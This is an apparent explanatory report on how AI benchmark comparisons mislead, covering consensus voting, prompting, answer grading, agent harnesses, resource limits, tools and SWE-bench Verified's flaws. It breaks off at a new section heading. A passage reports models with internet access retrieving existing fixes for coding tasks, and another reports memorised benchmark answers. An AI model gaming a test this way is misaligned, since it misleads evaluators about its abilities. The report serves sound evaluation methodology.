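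Some of the press took the chart at face value. Beebom's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 3; Reasoning Model Beats o3-mini and DeepSeek R1* reported that Grok 3 did much better than competing models on the new contest.

The Grok scores used the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, while the o3-mini-high score came from single attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures on both measures. Its score for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, comes from MathArena, which tests models on mathematics contests.

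| Model | Single attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not in the chart |

On single attempts, o3-mini-high leads Grok 3 by 9.3 points and Grok 3 mini by 4.6. AIME has two papers of 15 problems each, so o3-mini-high's lead is about three problems over Grok 3 and between one and two over Grok 3 mini. This is limited evidence, but it points the opposite way from the chart's headline scores.

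These numbers don't show which model would score highest if all three had 64 votes. To match Grok 3, o3-mini-high would need to gain 6.7 points from voting. That is plausible, since Grok 3 gained 16 points and Grok 3 mini gained 8.8, but o3-mini-high starts higher and has less room to improve. Voting also changes the order of xAI's own models, putting Grok 3 ahead of Grok 3 mini, which leads on single attempts.

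xAI did not hide what it had done. Its post labelled the 93.3% "cons@64", and the company published the single-attempt scores too. But few readers outside the field would know what the label means, and the post's next sentence gives scores on two other tests without saying whether they also came from votes.

The chart was unclear even to people who follow AI closely. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces an X post by a user trying to work out what the light blue part of the bars meant. If it showed the benefit of extra attempts, the user wrote, then Grok 3 was really at the level of o1, and xAI was about nine months behind OpenAI. Readers could therefore conclude that xAI was ahead or well behind, depending on how they read the shading.

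Boris Power, who worked at OpenAI, accused the Grok team of having incentives to "cheat and deceive" and wrote that o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used", and attached a chart of AIME 2024 scores.

Babuschkin had a point about the chart's style, since OpenAI's o1 announcement had used solid bars for single attempts and shading for votes of 64. But Data Phoenix objects that OpenAI's comparison made a different argument, showing that its new o3-mini-high, with one attempt, beat its older o1 even when o1 had 64 votes. Voting favored the older model in that comparison, which made the new model's win more impressive, whereas in xAI's chart it favored the model xAI was promoting.

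Power's claim was also too broad, at least if it covered the whole Grok 3 family. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. It would have been fair to say that xAI's smaller model was competitive with OpenAI's but that the AIME 2025 chart exaggerated its position.

Some participants thought the amount of computing each model used mattered more than the number of attempts. One X user, Teortaxes, argued that o3-mini-high's single attempt deserved more scrutiny too, since the "high" setting lets the model reason for longer. The objection is reasonable, because one long attempt can use more computing than several short ones. Still, a vote among 64 attempts uses roughly 64 times as much computing as one attempt by the same model at the same setting, and a buyer would want to know that.

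The distinction also becomes less clear if a company builds voting into a product. A user then asks one question, and the software collects many answers but shows only the winner. For that product, the voted score describes ordinary use. It is fair to compare it with a rival's single-attempt score as long as the comparison includes price and waiting time, and nobody attributes the result to the model alone.

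Grok 3 had a precedent in 2023, when Google promoted Gemini Ultra with a score based on 32 samples per question.

### Getting easy questions right every time

High single-attempt scores can hide unreliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all from Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. To get credit for a family, a model must answer each of its four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

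The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five solved every family when they had four attempts. When they had to be right every time, they solved 85.8% of families on average, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The stricter measure also separates models that look almost equal on the ordinary one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, also in the top five, was at most about two points behind. On complete families, Astra scored 92.4% and Carbon 80.5%, a gap of almost 12 points.

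Astra's mistakes cluster in a small number of families. If they were spread randomly across all questions, its chance of getting 16 answers right in a row would be 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, but its actual score is 92.4%. In this respect Astra is more like model A than model B, although there is no family that it always fails.

This matters for agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with a small error rate can still fail most many-step tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would finish a 23-step job without a mistake slightly less than half the time. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and the agent never notices one, so it is probably too pessimistic for real work.

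The test was also designed to find failures. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results therefore exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a low score may reflect poor visual perception more than inconsistency on text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got full marks on 73.7% of families, which is weak evidence about how reliably it writes code or summarises documents.

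Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on these questions in a single attempt. The comparable figure for the top models is 96% to 98%. A headline claiming that people still beat AI at easy questions, based on the top models' 85.8%, would repeat the mistake in the Grok 3 chart by comparing a single-attempt score, this time the human one, with a score that reflects multiple attempts.

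## Checking prompts and answer formats

Two models that each get one attempt per question can still face different tests, because testers word their prompts differently and use different rules to read the answers. Most of these choices change a score by a few points, but some change it by tens.

### What goes into a prompt

The simplest prompt is a question and an instruction. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gives five versions for multiple-choice reasoning questions. One tells the model to give "only the letter of the correct option", and another tells it to think step by step and put the letter on the last line.

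Asking for steps can help because a model writes its answer one piece at a time, and a model that must give the letter immediately can't work anything out first. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) traces this method, called chain-of-thought prompting, to two papers from 2022. One used examples with the reasoning written out, and the other found that a short phrase asking for reasoning could be enough. Today's reasoning models write out steps without being asked.

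The instruction can also reduce accuracy. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which gives models cognitive tasks designed for children, found that it lowered the smallest models' accuracy on a vocabulary task by 23.5 points. These models reached their output limit before giving an answer that the grading program could read.

A prompt may also contain solved examples, which is called few-shot prompting. A "5-shot" prompt has five examples and a "zero-shot" prompt has none. Older models often needed examples to show them what kind of answer the tester expected. Examples can lower the performance of newer models, as *From Medprompt to o1* found with OpenAI's o1.

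The system message is an instruction that comes before the question, such as "You are a helpful assistant." In *LEVANTE-bench*, a system message describing the model as an expert raised the score of the larger of two InternVL models by 12.7 points on a reasoning task and lowered the smaller one's by 20.3. That message alone would change the difference between their scores by 33 points.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) investigated why a DeepSeek model scored below its published results on school mathematics problems. The model scored 38% to 44% on 100 questions across three prompt formats, so the prompt was probably not the cause. The paper attributes the gap to temperature, which was 0 in its tests and 0.6 in the published ones. That is plausible, but the three trials don't test this explanation because they all used a temperature of 0.

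### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, a competitor to OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote that Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts, whose score the benchmark's creators put at 89.8%. Google compared this with 86.4% for GPT-4.

GPT-4's figure was OpenAI's own, from a prompt with five solved examples. Ultra's came from a procedure that Google's *Gemini*, the technical report, calls uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought:

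1. The model answers the question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program finds the most common of the 32 answers.
3. If that answer's share is above a set threshold, it becomes the final answer.
4. Otherwise the program discards all 32 and uses the answer that the model gives directly, without reasoning.

Google set the threshold separately for each model, using questions outside the test. Suppose it was 60%. If 24 of the 32 attempts chose C, the final answer would be C. If only 13 attempts chose the most common answer, the direct answer would count instead.

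Most of Ultra's gain came from the fallback in step 4. Ultra's direct answers scored 84.0%, an ordinary majority vote among the 32 attempts scored 85.0%, and adding the fallback raised the score to 90.0%. When Ultra's attempts disagreed, its direct answer must have been right more often than the majority answer. GPT-4 rose from 84.2% to 87.3% under the same procedure, but a majority vote alone gave it the same gain.

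| What each model did | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's headline: routing for Ultra, five examples for GPT-4 | 90.0% | 86.4% | 3.6 |
| Five examples for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Routing for both | 90.0% | 87.3% | 2.7 |
| Direct answers from both, tested by Google | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |

Critics of the headline usually cite the second row, in which GPT-4 wins. That row is also a weak comparison, because Google tested Ultra and OpenAI tested GPT-4. When Google ran both models and used their direct answers, they scored almost the same.

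The direct and five-example scores are the better guide to which model did better when asked plainly. They suggest a close contest, perhaps with GPT-4 slightly ahead. The routed scores are a fair but narrower comparison of how the models did with this particular method and 32 attempts. Ultra won that comparison, but Google had chosen the method that gave Ultra its highest score and had less reason to look for the one that suited GPT-4.

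*Steering at the Frontier*, a paper from OpenAI's partner Microsoft, reports that a couple of days' work on prompts raised GPT-4's score to 90.10%, just above Ultra's 90.04%. The method combined repeated elaborate prompts with simple ones. It relied on confidence scores that OpenAI did not yet offer to the public, and Microsoft used a newer version of GPT-4, so this wasn't a controlled comparison either. Still, the result suggests that much of Ultra's lead came from the effort Google had put into prompting.

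Google's headline pair of scores answers neither question. Mai and Liang (2024) state in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that the comparison was not controlled. The scores do support the claim that Ultra had set a record, if a record means the highest score yet published under any method. The claim about human experts also depends on the method, because Ultra scored about six points below them when given five examples.

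For a set of grade-school mathematics problems in the same table, Google again compared Ultra's majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 score that used no vote, as it had for MMLU. On two other tests, both models were given the same number of examples, and Ultra led by 0.3 points on a harder mathematics test and 0.5 on a set of reasoning tasks. It led by 7.4 points on the programming test HumanEval, where neither model was given examples.

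Google disclosed all of this, but some of it only in the technical report, which gives both models' scores under both methods in its main table and breaks down the gain in an appendix. The text of the launch post mentions only a "new benchmark approach" that lets Gemini think more carefully, and links to the report. A later version of Google's Gemini web page labels GPT-4's 86.4% as "5-shot" and adds a footnote that earlier models' evaluations "use different prompting techniques". A reader would still need the report to learn that the order reversed when both models had five examples.

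The Decoder read the report and told its readers about the reversal, but TechSpot's *Google unveils Gemini AI, a direct GPT competitor amid OpenAI's internal strife* compared 90% with 86.4% without naming either method. *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, from a specialist newsletter, rightly called the result misleading but said that Ultra had used 32 solved examples in the prompt, when 32 was the number of attempts at the question.

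### How the grader reads an answer

A model's score on the same questions can also depend on how a program finds the model's answer. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard for open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that all ran MMLU with five examples in the prompt.

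| Program | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark creators' code | The most probable of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Stanford's HELM | The text that the model would write next | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 | The most probable full answer, letter and wording together | 48.8% | 52.7% |

LLaMA led Falcon by about seven points in two of the programs and trailed it by four in the third. The prompts differed only slightly, such as in whether they named the subject or put "Choices:" before the options, so the scoring rule is the likelier cause of the reversal. EleutherAI's harness has since changed to match the original, but the problem was wider than one program. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found that reordering the options or changing how the answer was selected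 could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking.

Many companies don't give outsiders access to their models' probabilities, so testers now usually have the model write a response and then search the text for its answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how much the search rule can matter. It reports one run of the open model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems, with the same saved answers marked under three different rules. Taking the last number in the text gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that looked for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.6%.

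Failures to extract answers affect some models more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching program could not find an answer in 32.4% of a small Llama-3 model's responses on GPQA, compared with 3.6% for the largest Gemma-3 model. Comparing the two models' scores would partly measure how well they follow formatting instructions. That may matter to a customer whose software has to read the answers, but it is weak evidence of how much science the models know.

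Hugging Face found a similar problem on its leaderboard's mathematics test, which required each model to end with a set sentence containing its answer. Many models answered correctly but phrased the ending differently and got no credit. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that re-marking 3,751 models with a better program raised their scores by 4.66 points on average. The scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a mathematical box notation that the old program couldn't read.

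Testers also have to decide what to do when they can't find an answer in a model's response. They can mark the response wrong, leave it out, or, as *ABCD* (2026) does, pick an option at random. Suppose a third of a model's answers on a four-option test are unreadable and it gets 60% of the rest right. It scores 40% if the unreadable answers count as wrong, 60% if they are left out, and about 48% if they are replaced with random guesses. The choice hardly matters when nearly every answer is readable. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used an AI model to find the answers, with pattern matching as a backup, and had to leave out fewer than 0.1% of them.

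### How much prompts matter now

Better grading removes much of the apparent effect of wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% on a school science test, depending on the prompt, when a program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. When another AI model judged Gemma-2's written answers, the standard deviation across the 12 prompts was only half a percentage point.

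Wording still affected individual answers. Human markers checked Gemma-2's answers to a sample of 50 GPQA Diamond questions, each asked with 12 prompts. The model was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of the questions. The average can stay steady because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

Prompts for the same test vary, as Epoch AI found when it compared four software libraries. EleutherAI's template for GPQA Diamond ends with an instruction to think step by step. One of OpenAI's templates includes the same instruction and also requires a last line in the form "Answer: B". A template that OpenAI published with its open gpt-oss models calls for only the letter of the final answer, and one from the company Groq requires the fixed last line but not the steps. Some libraries add a system message, and one varies it by model.

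When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, its average scores stayed between 74% and 80%. Repeated runs with the same setup varied about as much. Epoch AI concludes that prompts usually matter little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks.

*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, seems to contradict this. It reproduced four benchmarks and found that prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points, in opposite directions for different types of task.

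The two results are compatible. Epoch AI's six-point spread is within the paper's range, and a test with only 198 questions could not reliably separate a real effect of that size from chance. Epoch AI therefore showed only that any effect of prompts was too small for this test to detect, not that prompts have no effect.

The tasks differed too. Epoch AI tested one reasoning model on one multiple-choice test, and reasoning models work through a problem whether or not they are told to. The ICML paper included engineering problems that combine calculation with images, where instructions can affect a model's approach more. Because the direction of the effect depends on the task, a reader can't correct for it by adding a few points to one model's score.

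When two reasoning models take a multiple-choice science test, a difference in prompt wording is a minor concern as long as the grader can read both models' answers. On engineering problems, a lead of less than about nine points means little if the prompts differed. Agent tests call for at least as much caution, since Epoch AI finds that prompts can have a large effect on the results.

### Whether everyone should get the same prompt

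The obvious solution seems to be giving every model the same prompt, which Mai and Liang tried with MMLU. Most of their scores were close to the developers' own, but some differed by as much as five points. GPT-4 scored 82.4% instead of 86.4%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 84.6% instead of 86.8%. This widened Claude's lead over GPT-4 from 0.4 points in Anthropic's launch table to 2.2. Part of the change may come from the version of GPT-4 tested, because OpenAI's original score was for an internal version.

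Even in this test, Mai and Liang had to make an exception for Claude 3, which replied in full sentences when the grader expected a letter. They added an instruction to answer with only a single letter. Without it, the grader would have applied the same rule to every model and marked Claude's correct answers wrong.

The same prompt can also suit one model better than another, as the expert message did in *LEVANTE-bench*. *LEVANTE-bench* tried many prompts and favoured the one under which the worst-performing model did best. This avoids a prompt that makes one model do unusually badly, but it may understate a model that would do much better with different instructions. To measure the most that each model can do, evaluators have to give each its own best prompt and put similar effort into finding it for both.

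## Checking tools, agent software and task subsets

A model needs little more than a prompt to answer a multiple-choice question. To fix a bug in a large program, it also needs a harness, the software that lets it open files, run commands, look at the results and try again.

### What the harness does

Epoch AI uses a fairly simple set-up for SWE-bench Verified, the test of 500 real software bugs. The harness sends the model a description of the bug, a list of tools, and a budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The model replies with a command, such as one to open a file. The harness runs the command and sends back the output and the remaining budget. This repeats until the model finishes or exceeds the budget, and hidden tests then check the code as it stands. The model has no internet access, and Epoch AI deletes the part of the project's history that contains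 the human fix.

All these choices can affect the score. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default chart. Marie adds that a harness determines when to retry a failed step and how to handle a crash.

On long tasks, an agent's record of commands and outputs can also outgrow the amount of text the model can read at once. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three harnesses. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode shorten the record when it gets too long, but the minimal mini-SWE-agent doesn't. When mini-SWE-agent ran Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 45 hard tasks, 11 attempts ended because the record no longer fitted, though the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too.

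A single reply can also hit the length limit. On a larger set of 445 tasks, this happened to Qwen in 52 attempts with Claude Code, which prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do that, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit; 33 of those failed. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but the gain was small enough that it could be chance.

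Even the way a harness calls a model can change its score. MiniMax (2025) reports that its M2 model scored 87 on Tau², a test of customer-service work, when the harness sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, and 64 when the harness discarded that reasoning. The gap was 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a web-research test, and only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, MiniMax blames OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface, which cannot pass the reasoning back. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that an outside tester who called every model through that interface could seriously underrate M2.

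### How much the harness changes a score

Epoch AI considers the harness the biggest influence on scores in agent tests. It reports that switching harnesses changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, more than the eight-point gap between Meta and Anthropic on DeepSWE in September 2026. Liu and Han cite a case in which the same harness and model scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

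Liu and Han suspected that many published harness effects were partly chance, because most studies had run each combination of model and harness only once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus had found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run a tester picks. Liu and Han therefore tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hard tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as repeating a run. Switching the model changed 26%.

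No harness was best for all seven models. The large differences came from particular pairings of harness and model, and they did not always favor the same harness. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

This is good evidence that a better harness doesn't add the same number of points to every model. It also gives less reason to trust comparisons between labs, because a ranking can change when a harness suits one model and not its rival. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) found such changes among the leading models when it tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records.

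| Harness | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI's own) | 64.7% | 60.0% | 4.7 |
| Pi | 65.3% | 61.0% | 4.3 |
| OpenClaw | 62.4% | 60.0% | 2.4 |
| Hermes | 64.7% | 65.3% | −0.6 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic's own) | 55.4% | 63.0% | −7.6 |
| Average | 62.5% | 61.9% | 0.6 |

A publisher could put either company ahead by choosing the harness. Koc and colleagues also found that, across 11 models, the choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness less than half a percent. But those models' average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, which is wide enough to make any harness effect look small. Among the five best models, the choice of model explained 65.6% of the variation and the choice of harness 16.5%. The top three models were only 1.1 points apart on average, while switching the harness moved each of their scores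 by 5 to 12 points.

Other studies also differ on how much the harness (the agent software) matters. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the harness reversed the order of two models in 6 of 9 comparisons. It used only 100 tasks, so some of the reversals may be due to chance. A difference between two working harnesses could easily explain a 3-point lead but is unlikely to explain a 30-point one.

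Part of a harness effect may also have little to do with ability. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152, mostly because they failed to name the files they had relied on. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed for that reason alone in eight of nine attempts with Codex and in one of nine with OpenClaw. *ShellBench* calls for some caution because several of its authors maintain OpenClaw and GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks. Neither fact seems likely to explain why Astra did so much worse in Claude Code.

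Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their harness. Epoch AI found larger effects on weaker models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found the same on one measure of success, with a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its variation across harnesses. When only full credit counted, the correlation was 0.16. In *ShellBench*, which also gives no partial credit, the median spread between harnesses was larger for the top five models (9.9 points) than for all 11 (6.2 points).

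### Memory, time and crashes

The computer an agent works on can affect its score too. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six different limits on these resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the recommended amounts strictly enforced, and the share of tasks that crashed was 0.5% instead of 5.8%.

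Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount cut crashes to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut crashes by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points. With more memory, the agent could install large software packages and run demanding tests that the limit had ruled out.

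A memory limit can therefore favour one model's way of working. On one statistics task, some models first install standard data-science packages and run out of memory before they write any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards unless testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

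Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes exceeded its output limit, and the maintainers had not turned on a setting that might have helped. Readers can tell from the version number which scores are still valid. Testers need only regrade old answers when the second number changes, but they must run the models again when the first does, so a score from version 3.0 shouldn't appear beside one from 4.0.

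### With tools and without

Tools can change a score even on tests that are not mainly about using a computer. On materials-science problems, o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them. A footnote in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) repeats the company's earlier warning against comparing AIME scores from models that had tools with those from models that did not.

OpenAI's own scores show why it matters whether a model used tools. On AIME 2025, the older and smaller o4-mini scored 99.5% when it could run Python code, while GPT-5 scored 94.6% without tools. A reader who missed the labels would think OpenAI's new flagship was nearly five points worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists o4-mini at 92.7% without tools, which puts GPT-5 ahead by about two points.

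The same post gives GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam as 24.8% without tools. In September 2026, Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools. Fable 5.1 has surely improved on GPT-5, but the tools may also account for some of the 40-point difference, and we can't tell how much from these two scores. A label on one row also doesn't apply to the whole table. In the developers' post, the row for FrontierMath, two above Humanity's Last Exam, gives scores with Python.

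Scores with tools are often more useful, since most people who use these models for work have tools available. But a model with internet access can look up the answers to many public benchmarks. Cursor, which sells coding software and develops its own models, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions on the coding test SWE-bench Pro. After Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

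Opus lost 14 points, much less than the share of tasks on which it had looked up the fix, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without help. Composer lost more, so Opus's lead grew from 12.4 points to 19. Open access had raised both scores and hidden part of the difference between the models. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the fix in 71% of attempts.

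### SWE-bench Verified across the labs

The labs ran SWE-bench Verified differently, and Anthropic repeatedly changed its own set-up, but the benchmark appeared in so many launch tables that it looked like a common standard.

| Model | Tasks | Disclosed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off |
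| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4, mean of 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on, mean of 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, mean of 5 runs |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | Mean of 4 runs |
| GPT-5 | 477 | High reasoning effort, extra prompt |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file and submit tools, mean of 10 runs |

Changes in tools, prompts and reasoning settings matter more here than the number of runs, because they can raise or lower the score. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists a gain of 0.52 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and notes that Anthropic had changed the prompt for the newer model. Anthropic had also turned reasoning on, so the gain is almost no evidence that Opus 4.6 was better at fixing bugs.

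OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly. OpenAI says the same prompt did not help the older o3, so the comparison between those two models seems fair. Other companies' models may not have had such a prompt.

### What a missing task can do to a score

OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions did not reliably pass on its computers. If a model scored 80% on the remaining 477 tasks, its score on all 500 would be between 76.3%, if it failed every omitted task, and 80.9%, if it solved them all.

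The general formula, for a score s on m tasks out of N, is:

lowest possible score = s × m ÷ N

highest possible score = (s × m + N − m) ÷ N

When 23 of 500 tasks are missing, the range of possible scores on the full set is always 4.6 points wide. For the 489 tasks that Anthropic used with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is 2.2 points wide.

GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August 2025, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reported that it had outperformed Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 74.5%. But GPT-5's score left out 23 of the 500 tasks, so its result on the full set could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%. To beat Opus, it would have had to solve about two thirds of the missing tasks. It may well have been able to, but the published scores didn't establish that.

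The effect of leaving out tasks is probably much smaller than the worst case. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks from its runs, which could shift a score by at most 3.2 points. When it checked GPT-5 mini's results on an official leaderboard, removing those tasks changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one run on that leaderboard had also solved 11 of the 16, so they were not all impossible. If a lead is larger than the worst-case shift, the excluded tasks need no further checking. They could still account for a lead of 0.4 points, though a difference in harness could matter more.

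### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. The first was faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name, so a model can fix the bug correctly and still fail.

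The second reason was that models had been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task, and all three reproduced fixes or details from some task descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. One lab's model might therefore score higher than another's because it has memorised more of the benchmark.

Later scores support this concern. By September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and had stopped running the test on new models. OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A model that scores 97% on all 500 tasks fails only 15, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. Either its training data included the fixes, or it has become very good at predicting what the hidden tests require.

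OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

### One common harness or each lab's own

Testers disagree about whether to run every model in the same harness. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, does so for fairness, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. If only the model changes, a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the model. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model invites testers to keep adjusting it until the score on that benchmark goes up. The adjustments may not help with other work.

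The objection to a common harness is that it may handicap some models, because developers train them to work with particular tools. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness's records lost up to 29 points when run in another. A common harness can also give an advantage to the company that made it. When run in Claude Code, Astra scored 7.1 points below its own average in *ShellBench*, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its own.

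Still, leading models don't seem to depend much on their developers' agent software to score well. Claude Opus 5.5 did not get its best score in Claude Code on Liu and Han's hard tasks. It did on their larger set, but the lead of about 2 points was not statistically significant. Fable 5.2 did best in Hermes and Astra in Pi, neither of which was made by the model's developer. Snorkel AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 65.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Google's Gemini CLI and at 73.9% in the benchmark maintainers' Terminus 2. Five weaker models in *ShellBench*, four of them from Anthropic's competitors, got their best scores in Claude Code.

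A third-party harness is therefore a reasonable default for comparing models, though it isn't completely neutral. Epoch AI tries to make comparisons fairer by offering every model both an Anthropic-style file editor and an OpenAI-style tool for changing code. The choice of harness also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company deciding which coding product to buy should compare whole products, including their harnesses. An official assessing what a model could do for an attacker needs results from the best harness available, because the attacker could use it too.

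Publishing both kinds of result would serve all these readers. Astra in Codex scored 64.7% and Fable 5.2 in Claude Code scored 63.0%, a 1.7-point lead for OpenAI's pairing. When each model uses whichever of the five harnesses suits it best, both score 65.3%. When both use the same harness, the result ranges from a 4.7-point lead for Astra to a 7.6-point lead for Fable, depending on the harness. Any one of these comparisons could support a confident headline, but together they suggest that the models are about equally good at these tasks.

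Picking each model's best harness after seeing the results favors lucky runs, so testers should choose the harness on one set of tasks and score the model with it on another, as *Harness-Bench* does. They should also report the cost. Liu and Han found that running GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as running it in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. They recommend publishing a repeat run beside every claimed difference between harnesses, so readers can see how much the score varies when the same setup is run again.

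## Checking that the model tested is the model people can use

Testing models in a shared harness is little help if the model tested isn't the one readers have in mind. Developers often change a model between announcement and release, and Meta once submitted a specially tuned variant to a leaderboard. Even after release, the same model name can refer to several levels of reasoning effort, or to a service that sends some questions to a different model. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, many companies can run it, and some run it badly.

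### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

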